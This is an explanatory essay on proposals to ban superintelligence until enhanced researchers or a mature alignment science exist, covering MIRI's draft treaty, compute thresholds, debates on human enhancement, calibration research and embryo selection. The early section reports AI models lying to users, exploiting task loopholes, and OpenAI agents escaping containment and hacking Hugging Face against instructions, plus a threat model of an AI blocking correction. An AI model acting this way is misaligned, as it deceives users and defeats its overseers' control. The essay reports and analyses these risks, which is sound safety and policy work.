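# Holding Back Superintelligence Until Enhanced Humans or a Mature Alignment Science Can Build It Safely

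## What the ban would wait for

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many AI companies openly say they intend to, and since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to stop them. Some want a permanent ban, while others want a halt (an enforced stop to AI development beyond a set limit) that ends once someone can build superintelligence safely. The builders they propose include people with artificially raised intelligence, whole brain emulations (computer simulations of particular brains, detailed enough to think and act as those brains would), and ordinary researchers with a proven science to work from. The case for a temporary halt depends a good deal on what must happen before it ends.

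The wait should secure alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend. This is hard because engineers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Instead, an automated process called training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on its tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can then set a goal by editing the weights by hand, or say with any certainty why the system made a particular choice. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for over two decades, and their evidence comes from systems far weaker than a superintelligence. Users can talk these models out of their safeguards fairly easily.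 Despite their developers' best efforts, the models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes lie to users. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a more serious recent case, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. In messages to one another, the agents acknowledged that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

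Humanity survived all of this, and the engineers could study what went wrong. Advocates of a halt think that this way of learning stops working at some level of capability. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead." Developers can only try out an alignment method on systems too weak to do permanent harm. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest problems to appear only in systems strong enough that humanity could not recover from a failure. If such a system had goals that left no place for human control, it could also stop anyone from correcting it. The method would therefore get its first real test when a failure could no longer be undone.

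The claim most open to dispute here is that the decisive faults will stay hidden until it is too late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead assumes that safety research will go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can run it under constraints and probe it before release. Nobody has been able to observe which is right. Experts are also far from unanimous about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. That does not support Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but the case for a halt does not need near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue mostly from the 10% figure, a level of risk they say no other field of public safety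 would tolerate.

### From an indefinite moratorium to a waiting period

The idea in its present form goes back to March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign, explaining in a TIME essay dated 29 March that the letter asked for too little. Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. The essay also called for a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky suggested one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

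In the essay, Yudkowsky also gave an early estimate of how long all this might take. He reasoned that more than sixty years passed between the first proposals for AI and the capabilities of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could well take at least half as long, which is thirty years or more. This is a guess by analogy, since the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection to how long capabilities took to develop. Yudkowsky also did not say who would do the work or how anyone would know that it was finished.

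*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025, partly filled the first gap. Its central claim is that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like present understanding, would lead to human extinction. This qualification leaves room for a later attempt with better techniques and understanding. In the book's online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that researchers with enhanced intelligence might make that attempt. Bostrom finds their position somewhat awkward, because they propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The two are consistent if "unlimited" means only that the treaty has no expiry date. MIRI's formula for the delay is "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary".

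The demand then spread well beyond MIRI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that development can proceed safely. A month later, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty. By September 2026, a bill to ban superintelligence had reached the US Congress, but it included no conditions for lifting the ban.

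### How the halt ends

People who agree that AI development should stop, or at least slow down, disagree widely about what should let it start again. At one extreme nothing does. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The campaign group Stop AI likewise wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. Neither proposal pairs its permanent ban with a relaxation condition, the term for a provision that loosens the limits once the world meets some stated requirement. (A relaxation condition that ends an agreement altogether is a termination condition.)

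A ban described as permanent could still end, because Congress can repeal any law it passes. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave this bill long odds of passing at all. He also quoted a supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a shorter period than "permanent" implies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a far lower bar than outperforming the best humans at everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reported the company's president as saying that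 it might count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI across all tasks. Read literally, the ban might cover products already in use.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and building powerful but controllable tools instead. He allows that humanity may later choose to go further, but the gates would stay closed by default, and anyone who wanted to open them would have to justify doing so. The closing chapter, *The choice before us*, makes going further depend on "strong safety guarantees" and a meaningful global dialogue.

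Yudkowsky and Soares would wait for human enhancement, which means raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, medical or electronic means. In the supplement they call it the most promising of several options worth pursuing, and expect that a large number of enhanced researchers would still need years or decades to solve alignment. The MIRI draft does not specify who does the work. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, which would probably require, among other things, a mature science of alignment. The two positions are close, because enhanced researchers are a means of producing that science. But they might not succeed, so a treaty that ended just because enhanced people had arrived would end too early.

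The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the scenario, describes that decade as one spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project's researchers do not believe people can prevent superintelligence, only that they can slow it down enough to be ready.

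Bostrom would pause latest and for the shortest time. He thinks developers should in many cases move quickly until they have a sufficiently capable system, then delay its full deployment, often for months or a few years, while safety research is most productive. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard this as pausing too late, since the dangerous system would already exist.

### What the MIRI draft would stop and allow

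The MIRI draft is among the most detailed of the proposals that wait for something, so it gives the best idea of what such a halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and govern the agreement through an Executive Council. The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and MIRI's *Summary* adds that inspectors from both leading powers would have to approve each one on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a tighter cap of 10^23, since otherwise developers could keep improving their strongest existing systems.

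These limits are well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The draft would also require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into a monitored facility. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them, the most an owner could keep outside such a facility, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week if they ran continuously at that speed, but would need two years to reach the prohibited one. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

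The ban on some research is the controversial part. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they do not think a limit on computing power can last without it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years under a halt, the same capability would take roughly 59,000 times less computation, and a single H100 chip could achieve in about five hours what had once taken a run of 10^24 operations. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Sudden jumps would be even harder to handle. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of normal progress. An approach to AI outside the current paradigm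 might need little computing power from the start.

The longer the pause, the more it depends on restricting research. A two-year pause could tolerate a ninefold gain in efficiency by setting its threshold low enough, but a pause of several decades would fail if efficiency kept improving at that rate. Anyone who wants to wait for something slow must therefore accept restrictions on research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The draft would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many locations. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, which would make the rule easier to enforce.

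Under the ban, people could still use existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars. The coalition's technical body could also authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Allowing existing models assumes that none of them can automate much of AI development, and that assumption grows weaker with time. Scher and colleagues say that if developers have already trained such a system, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors. In November 2025 they thought their design would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Developers have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's Astra, so an agreement made now would leave more capable systems in use than Scher and colleagues had in mind.

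### Why decades

Scher and colleagues favor an agreement built to last for decades, mainly because it is uncertain how long alignment will take. Experts disagree about how hard the problem is, and some expect it to be very hard. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but it might also end before the work is done. Leaders could still end a longer agreement early if alignment turns out to be easier. Scher and colleagues add that governments will probably want at least some years to deal with problems that alignment would not solve, including mass unemployment, misuse, and the concentration of power in whoever controls the technology.

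The obvious shortcut is automated alignment research, using AI systems to work out how to align more capable ones. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if the field were far more cautious than it is now. But they think it would be irresponsible to rely on it, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and any system strong enough to solve it may itself be unaligned.

These arguments make a reasonable case for allowing a long halt, but a much weaker one for expecting the work to take decades. The draft does not estimate how many researchers alignment would need or how fast they would advance, and the TIME essay's figure of thirty years comes from an analogy. A long wait is better supported if the work depends on enhanced researchers, because someone has to produce them before they can start.

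### What would have to be true

The strategy amounts to a chain of five claims:

1. The halt holds, so that nobody builds a superintelligence in the meantime.
2. The awaited thing arrives, whether it is a group of enhanced researchers, a set of emulated brains or a mature science of alignment.
3. People can recognise its arrival, and can tell a sound method of alignment from one that merely looks sound.
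4. Someone has both the competence to make that judgement and enough trust from the parties for them to act on it.
5. The delay is worth its cost.

This section takes the first claim as given, because whether states would cheat on a treaty lasting decades is a large question of its own. If they would, the remaining claims hardly matter. Supporters of a permanent ban need only the first claim and some version of the last. Those who want the ban to end eventually also need the middle three.

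A ban that waits for enhanced humans or a mature alignment science can fail in three ways. If the condition for ending it is never met, the ban becomes permanent without anyone having chosen that. The result is much the same if the condition is met but the parties cannot agree that it has been, although that loss is avoidable. The worst failure is to announce by mistake that the condition has been met, because this ends the ban with official approval and brings on the failure it existed to prevent. That risk is a reason to set a very high standard of proof, but every increase in the standard lengthens the wait. Throughout the wait, people still face the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or human extinction from causes other than superintelligence. Bostrom counts this hazard against every year of delay and usually arrives at a pause far shorter than the decades MIRI's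 draft allows for.

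## The case for enhanced researchers, and the case against

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the people now attempting alignment are able to solve it, though they do not regard the problem as impossible. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humans are not yet intelligent enough for thinking they have a solution to be strong evidence that they do. They argue that knowing how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists do by altering the atoms' nuclei, ought to feel very different from merely being convinced that one knows, but that alchemists reliably failed to notice the difference.

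Modern scientists also grow attached to their theories, and a few never give them up, whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to limits in how careful and self-aware people are, which could change. In most fields the attachment does little lasting harm because later experiments expose the error, but a mistake with superintelligence may leave no chance to run them.

But some people need less correction than others. Einstein arrived at general relativity mainly by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made the effect plain. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. These people would still make plenty of mistakes, but when they expected to succeed, they would, even in an unfamiliar field.

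History supports this step less than the Einstein example implies. Isaac Newton was a dedicated alchemist, and Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they ask for somebody beyond Einstein. That reply is consistent, but it means even the greatest scientists on record lacked the trait the plan needs, so its supporters have to infer that the trait would appear in slightly more capable people.

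Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans to AI systems as the researchers mainly because humans come "pre-aligned". The cleverest people, they argue, have much the same brains, emotions and basic concern for others as everyone else, whereas engineers would have to put the right motives into an AI, and nobody knows how. Both plans hand the problem to a smarter mind and hope that it is trustworthy. The enhancement they propose is fairly modest, since the researchers would need only enough ability to design a superintelligence that they understood and would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

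Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies, so the plan only makes sense after a halt. They call its prospects very uncertain, advise governments to explore other routes as well, and tell readers who dislike enhancement that they can still support a shutdown. Their case for stopping therefore doesn't depend on enhancement, but their case that the stop would be temporary is weaker if enhanced researchers turn out to be unavailable or no better at the job.

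### How much smarter, and smarter at what

"One or two steps beyond Einstein" is vague. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, gives a more specific goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*: many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this corresponds to an IQ of 205. If ability followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen does not aim higher because every further change to the process that makes humans adds risk.

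The number also shows how much the plan relies on extrapolation. Nobody has studied such people, because there have probably never been any. Enhancers can only aim at what they can measure, and IQ is just a stand-in for what Benson-Tilsen wants, which includes wisdom, taste and philosophical ability.

### Benson-Tilsen's two essays

Benson-Tilsen wrote two essays in response to several people who asked whether enhancement would just produce more people capable of building dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives reasons to think that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of for the opposite view. Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to help on balance and does not believe many of the reasons in the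 second essay, but says that some "give me some real pause".

The simplest argument in favour is a reversal test. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would make them safer from AI. It would be odd if present intelligence were exactly the safest level, so more of it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen does not call this a proof, and the second essay contains a decent reply. Laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people as they are. A rapid change could upset whatever ability society now has to control dangerous technology, so the present level may be safer than the test implies.

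A better argument is that people who want superintelligence to turn out well may get only one attempt, so they have to understand the problem beforehand. Those who just want to build a powerful AI can keep trying, since their failures do no great harm and teach them something. Thinking matters most when people can't learn by experiment, so Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra intelligence should favour good outcomes over bad ones.

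*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues against enhanced researchers from the same lack of experiments. AI developers have working systems to improve, and a new training method can be combined with many existing designs, so thousands of people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers mostly learn which approaches cannot work, and each of them has to absorb those constraints before contributing much, so the work is hard to divide. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ measures poorly.

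The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Alignment would benefit mainly from a few people of extraordinary ability, while AI development would also benefit from many people who are only somewhat cleverer than before. So if early enhancement methods give many people a modest boost, dangerous AI research may speed up before the people Yudkowsky and Soares are waiting for arrive.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter people would see the danger. People deceive themselves much more easily about remote or abstract threats than about near ones, and understanding a threat makes it feel nearer. Anyone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle, even though the virus is invisible. AI researchers would also find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance if a large number of obviously brilliant people agreed that superintelligence was deadly. A reader who commented on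 the second essay objected that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. The comparison is crude, since many of them may have considered the arguments and disagreed, or have other work they care about. Still, it is some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't lead people to the conclusion Benson-Tilsen expects.

Enhancement might also weaken the motive for building superintelligence. Supporters of superintelligence promise cures, cheap energy and scientific discoveries, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that millions of human geniuses could supply these instead. This would help during a long halt, when governments would face growing pressure to lift the ban to get those benefits. But producing millions of geniuses would be a much larger programme than enhancing a team of alignment researchers.

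### What changes under a halt

Both essays are mostly about a world in which AI companies keep developing AI. One of the main objections is that speeding up alignment and AI development equally would still leave alignment behind. A halt removes that objection because, with large training runs banned, alignment researchers would no longer have to finish their work before AI companies build superintelligence.

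A halt makes another objection more serious, which is that enhanced people could also speed up AI research. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Inspectors can find a data centre, but Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. It also depends on difficult ideas, so smarter people would accelerate it more than most other work. A halt would therefore stop Red research but leave governments to police Blue research, which enhancement would speed up more.

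Enhancement would make a treaty like MIRI's harder to enforce, because it would increase the number of people with the skills for the restricted research and make the newcomers more able than the inspectors. Benson-Tilsen doubts that regulation would speed up enough to keep pace, because it depends less on brilliant ideas than on explaining the danger and giving people time to absorb it. Most of the people who need persuading would already be alive and would get little enhancement themselves.

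The halt and the enhancement programme could therefore work against each other. A government could reduce the conflict by enhancing only a small, supervised group. But Benson-Tilsen thinks limiting enhancement to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught, especially if the method is a reproductive technology that parents already use to avoid disease.

### Whether intelligence brings better judgment

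The alchemist argument depends on calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. In the standard example, given in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, 60% of the answers that a well-calibrated person rates 60% likely to be correct are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting that very intelligent people would be well calibrated about a new and treacherous problem.

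Intelligence does seem to help with ordinary problems. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, Dawson (2025) studied 3,946 people over fifty in England who had estimated their own chances of living to certain ages. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, allowing for differences in health and lifestyle. People in the lowest 2.5% for IQ made errors more than twice as large as people in the top 2.5%, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025). Dawson also used Mendelian randomisation, which compares people with more and fewer of the genetic variants linked to IQ. Because parents pass on variants by chance, the comparison somewhat resembles an experiment. The result held, which suggests that intelligence itself improves the estimates. This is directly relevant to embryo selection (choosing among IVF embryos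 by their genes), which would rely on variants of this kind.

An earlier paper by Dawson, *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), linked unrealistic optimism about money to low cognitive ability. In the tournaments described in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, volunteers who were more open-minded or had stronger inductive and numerical reasoning predicted world events more accurately. Short online training that warned people about overconfidence and other traps improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year relative to untrained forecasters, and such training is available now and much cheaper than enhancement.

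But these tests are relatively easy, because life expectancy has published tables and the questions in a forecasting tournament are answered soon enough to score. The top 2.5% in Dawson's comparison also begins at an IQ of about 130, far below 205. Psychologists disagree about how general overconfidence is. Some attribute part of it to experimenters choosing tricky questions, and it often shrinks or disappears when experimenters draw questions at random from everyday life. Aligning a superintelligence for the first time, though, looks much more like one of the tricky questions.

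Another problem for the alchemists was that they wanted to be right. Myside bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants to be true. The evidence for the plan is considerably worse on this point.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave people a table of results to interpret. People who were better with numbers did better when the table was about a skin treatment. But when the same figures were about gun control, people split along political lines, and the most numerate split furthest. This would be alarming for any plan that relies on cleverness, because it suggests that cleverness mainly makes people better at defending what they already believe.

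The finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, a representative sample twice the size of the original. Each participant took a nine-question numeracy test and then interpreted a table on one of five divisive topics, such as gun control or immigration. The experimenters randomly chose which answer the table supported. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were right more often overall, but this gap was almost exactly the same for them as for less numerate people.

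So clever people get more answers right, but they seem neither more nor less biased than others. In both studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), myside bias showed no reliable link with any of fifteen measures of individual difference, including the tendency to stop and reflect before answering. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews twenty-five years of such research. Almost every bias they studied was correlated with intelligence, and most were also correlated with a questionnaire on open-mindedness. Myside bias was the exception, and even people who said they welcomed contrary evidence were no better at avoiding it.

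Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the bias may belong to beliefs more than to people. Someone who reasons unfairly about one subject is often quite fair about another, while certain beliefs provoke unfair reasoning in almost everybody. These are mostly convictions, beliefs that people value, build their identity on and cannot easily check. A researcher's confidence in an alignment method could well become one. It might represent a life's work, the world would be waiting for it, and no decisive test would be possible until a superintelligence existed. (Most of these experiments concern politics, so the comparison is an inference.)

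None of this refutes Yudkowsky and Soares, who are talking about people far more able than any of the participants. Self-deception might fade at higher levels of ability, but it shows no sign of doing so within the range psychologists have measured. The plan needs it to disappear almost entirely.

If the bias does attach to beliefs, better organisation may help more than greater intelligence. A laboratory can have a method tested by people who did not invent it, or who would be pleased to see it fail. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* describes an informal planning exercise in which attitude and experience may also have mattered. Groups of smart young people kept declaring themselves about 90% sure of plans that then failed. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people from AI safety, did better overall. One of them found the correct plan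 at the first attempt, and another got it wrong but had given their plan suitably low odds. With so few people and no controls, this is only an anecdote, though it does concern the skill in question.

### Whether their motives would stay the same

"Pre-aligned" can only mean that enhanced people would start out with roughly the usual human motives, which include ambition, vanity and a readiness to favour their own side. People with those motives could be aligned with humanity on average and still not be safe to trust with designing a superintelligence, because an aligned system would do what its makers wanted, and its makers might be a few hundred enhanced people.

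Motives could also drift as ability grew. Benson-Tilsen considers this danger much greater for brain emulations than for methods that adjust an ordinary brain. Brain implants fall somewhere between the two. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recalls an epilepsy patient whose implanted electrode happened to cause erotic pleasure, and who neglected everything else to keep pressing the button. An implant meant to improve thinking would have a different purpose, but the case shows how directly a change to the brain can change what a person wants. The essay presents a fairly hopeful view, because people can observe their own minds in a way that AI developers cannot observe their systems, and better self-understanding might help enhanced people keep their values steady. It offers no experimental evidence for this, and concedes that any such scheme still means "trusting someone to be Good".

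Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fear of a power grab is reasonable. They also acknowledge a principal-agent problem, which commonly arises because people hired to act for others have their own interests. They expect both problems to be manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, enhancement proceeds slowly, and a well-designed institution gives the researchers the right incentives.

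The requirement of visible altruism works best for adults. An employer can look at how a forty-year-old has treated colleagues, or whether they kept promises when that required sacrifice, but nobody can assess an embryo this way. A programme that relied on genetic methods would have to produce a large group of people first and choose the trustworthy ones decades later, and the people it rejected would be just as intelligent as those it chose.

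Slow enhancement is a more convincing safeguard. Society could see how a slightly enhanced group behaved before anyone went further. Ordinary human bodies would also limit enhanced people, who could not copy themselves overnight as software can. But slow enhancement would take longer, and a government that had already waited for decades would be tempted to skip a step.

Institutions may not be able to oversee enhanced researchers, because people of ordinary ability would have to design the rules, at least at first, for people much more able than themselves. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that society would be worse at noticing when such people were mistaken, overconfident or lying. According to *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a group is safer than one isolated genius, who might go off in some strange direction. But Benson-Tilsen fears that a close-knit group would share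 its errors, stop criticising its own members and persuade everyone else to let it proceed. They could both be right, which would be a reason to have several separate teams with different backgrounds and an incentive to find fault with one another. Courts and rival laboratories already do this reasonably well, but no one has tried it with participants whose reasoning the judges could not follow.

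Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair point when they compare enhanced researchers with AI. A dishonest genius is a familiar kind of danger, and people have long experience of limiting one another's power, but no comparable experience with an AI whose motives nobody can read. Enhanced researchers compare less well with ordinary researchers taking longer, who would also be human and would be easier to supervise.

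### Whether they could refuse

An adult could volunteer for enhancement if a method that worked on adults existed. Benson-Tilsen concedes that a genetically engineered baby could not consent, but replies that its designers could also give it genes for exceptional health and sanity. This doesn't answer the objection about consent, because a healthy, stable child with a good life may still have been created to do a job that other people wanted done.

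Lack of consent cannot be the whole objection, since no child agrees to its genes or its upbringing, and many parents have children with some hope for what they will become. But enhanced children would face unusual pressure, even if no law compelled them to help. They would grow up knowing that a worldwide ban was meant to last until people like them could help, and that refusing might prolong it. Benson-Tilsen adds that parents might enlist their enhanced children in a cause, that a regime that forced enhancement on people might also force them to do AI research, and that hostility towards enhanced people might leave some of them bitter or reckless.

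A decent programme would therefore have to let the people it enhances become musicians or dentists. If alignment needed a thousand enhanced researchers and one enhanced person in twenty chose the work, the programme would have to raise twenty thousand people. The other nineteen thousand would do something else, and some of them might build AI. The true proportion could be even lower than one in twenty, since few highly intelligent people work on alignment today.

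The case for using human researchers depends on their good will, so forcing them to do the work would undermine the plan. If a government coerced them, they would have strong reasons to withhold that good will or deceive their supervisors. Raising children to believe in the mission would be gentler, but people tend to reason badly about beliefs they were raised to hold.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that creating a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" raises ethical issues, and say that people must weigh these against extinction if no other solution seems as promising. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, because the threat of extinction would not justify creating anyone for this purpose if adult volunteers could do the work, or if unenhanced researchers could do it given enough time.

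## Ways of raising human intelligence and how long they take

Which methods work will determine whether adults could volunteer for enhancement or somebody would have to raise children for the job. The only genetic method clinics sell today is embryo selection, which adds a few IQ points at best. Benson-Tilsen wants many people who are 105 points above average. Some methods might reach or approach that level, but each requires at least one step that nobody has yet managed in humans. The method Benson-Tilsen trusts most would also produce babies, who need about two decades to grow up.

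### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF) a clinic usually ends up with several embryos. It can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and work out a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then start with the highest-scoring embryo. Their average gain over an embryo picked at random is:

gain = predictor accuracy × within-family spread × selection intensity

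Accuracy here means the correlation between the score and the trait, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so they show only about half the genetic variance of the population. Halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, so the spread within a family is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points. Selection intensity is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for the best of five embryos, 1.54 for the best of ten and 3.24 for the best of a thousand.

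Selecting the best of ten embryos with a predictor whose accuracy is 0.4, roughly what the best predictors now reach, raises IQ by 0.4 × 10.6 × 1.54, or about 6.5 points. That is one-sixteenth of the target.

Even choosing among a thousand embryos would raise the gain only to about 14 points. If genes account for about 70% of the differences in IQ, as Benson-Tilsen assumes, no genetic score can have an accuracy above √0.7, or about 0.84. The best possible score would therefore also gain only about 14 points from ten embryos. Even with that score, a clinic would have to choose among something like 10^32 embryos to gain 105 points in a single round.

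Having everyone use the method would not be enough either. If all parents raised their children's IQ by 6.5 points this way, people with an IQ above 160 would become almost six times as common, which might do a lot for science in general. But we would still expect only 0.2 people with an IQ of 205 in a population of eight billion. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* (2026) points out that charities can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point by removing lead from children's surroundings. That is much cheaper per point than IVF, but it also does little for the top of the range.

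### Three points or eleven

Published estimates of the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos differ by a factor of almost four, mostly because they assume different levels of accuracy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave the highest estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples, assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, and found that the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 points above a random one. That gain is 7.5 × 1.54, which assumes a score that ranks the embryos perfectly on whatever produces the 7.5 points. This is equivalent to an accuracy of 0.71 in the formula above. No predictor of IQ came close to that in 2014, and none does now. Even with this assumption, Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably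 not drastic effects over fifty years.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing genetic score for IQ. They simulated embryos by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men and mixing each pair's DNA. The score explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ, a correlation of 0.21. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about three IQ points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one cycle of IVF, gained about 2.5.

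The average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues considered a more favourable future where the score explains 15% of the differences in IQ, and where the score and the parents' own IQs together capture the whole genetic contribution. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125, and about one chance in four of being below the population average.

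All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, and often it doesn't. Some embryos don't survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents frequently end up with their second or third choice. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With the best genetic score available in 2016, a theoretical gain of three IQ points shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7. Today's scores are more than twice as accurate, so the same reasoning suggests a gain of roughly one to two points for an ordinary patient.

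### Why scores do worse among siblings

A score that predicts well in the population can still be poor at telling embryos apart. Geneticists build these scores by comparing large numbers of mostly unrelated people, and the scores partly reflect things other than how a person's own genes affect the brain. A variant may be more common in an ancestry group that has better schools. Or it may influence how parents behave, so that children who carry it also grow up in a more stimulating home. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that these effects don't help rank siblings, because siblings have the same ancestry and the same parents. Couples also tend to resemble each other, which can leave less genetic variation among their embryos.

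Companies that sell embryo selection therefore need to test their scores on siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* makes this point about the whole industry, since its customers always compare genomes from one family. The sceptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* concludes from a large sibling study that the usual kind of score could never explain more than 14% of the differences in IQ within families. At that limit, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about six IQ points. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two results typically differ by eight points.

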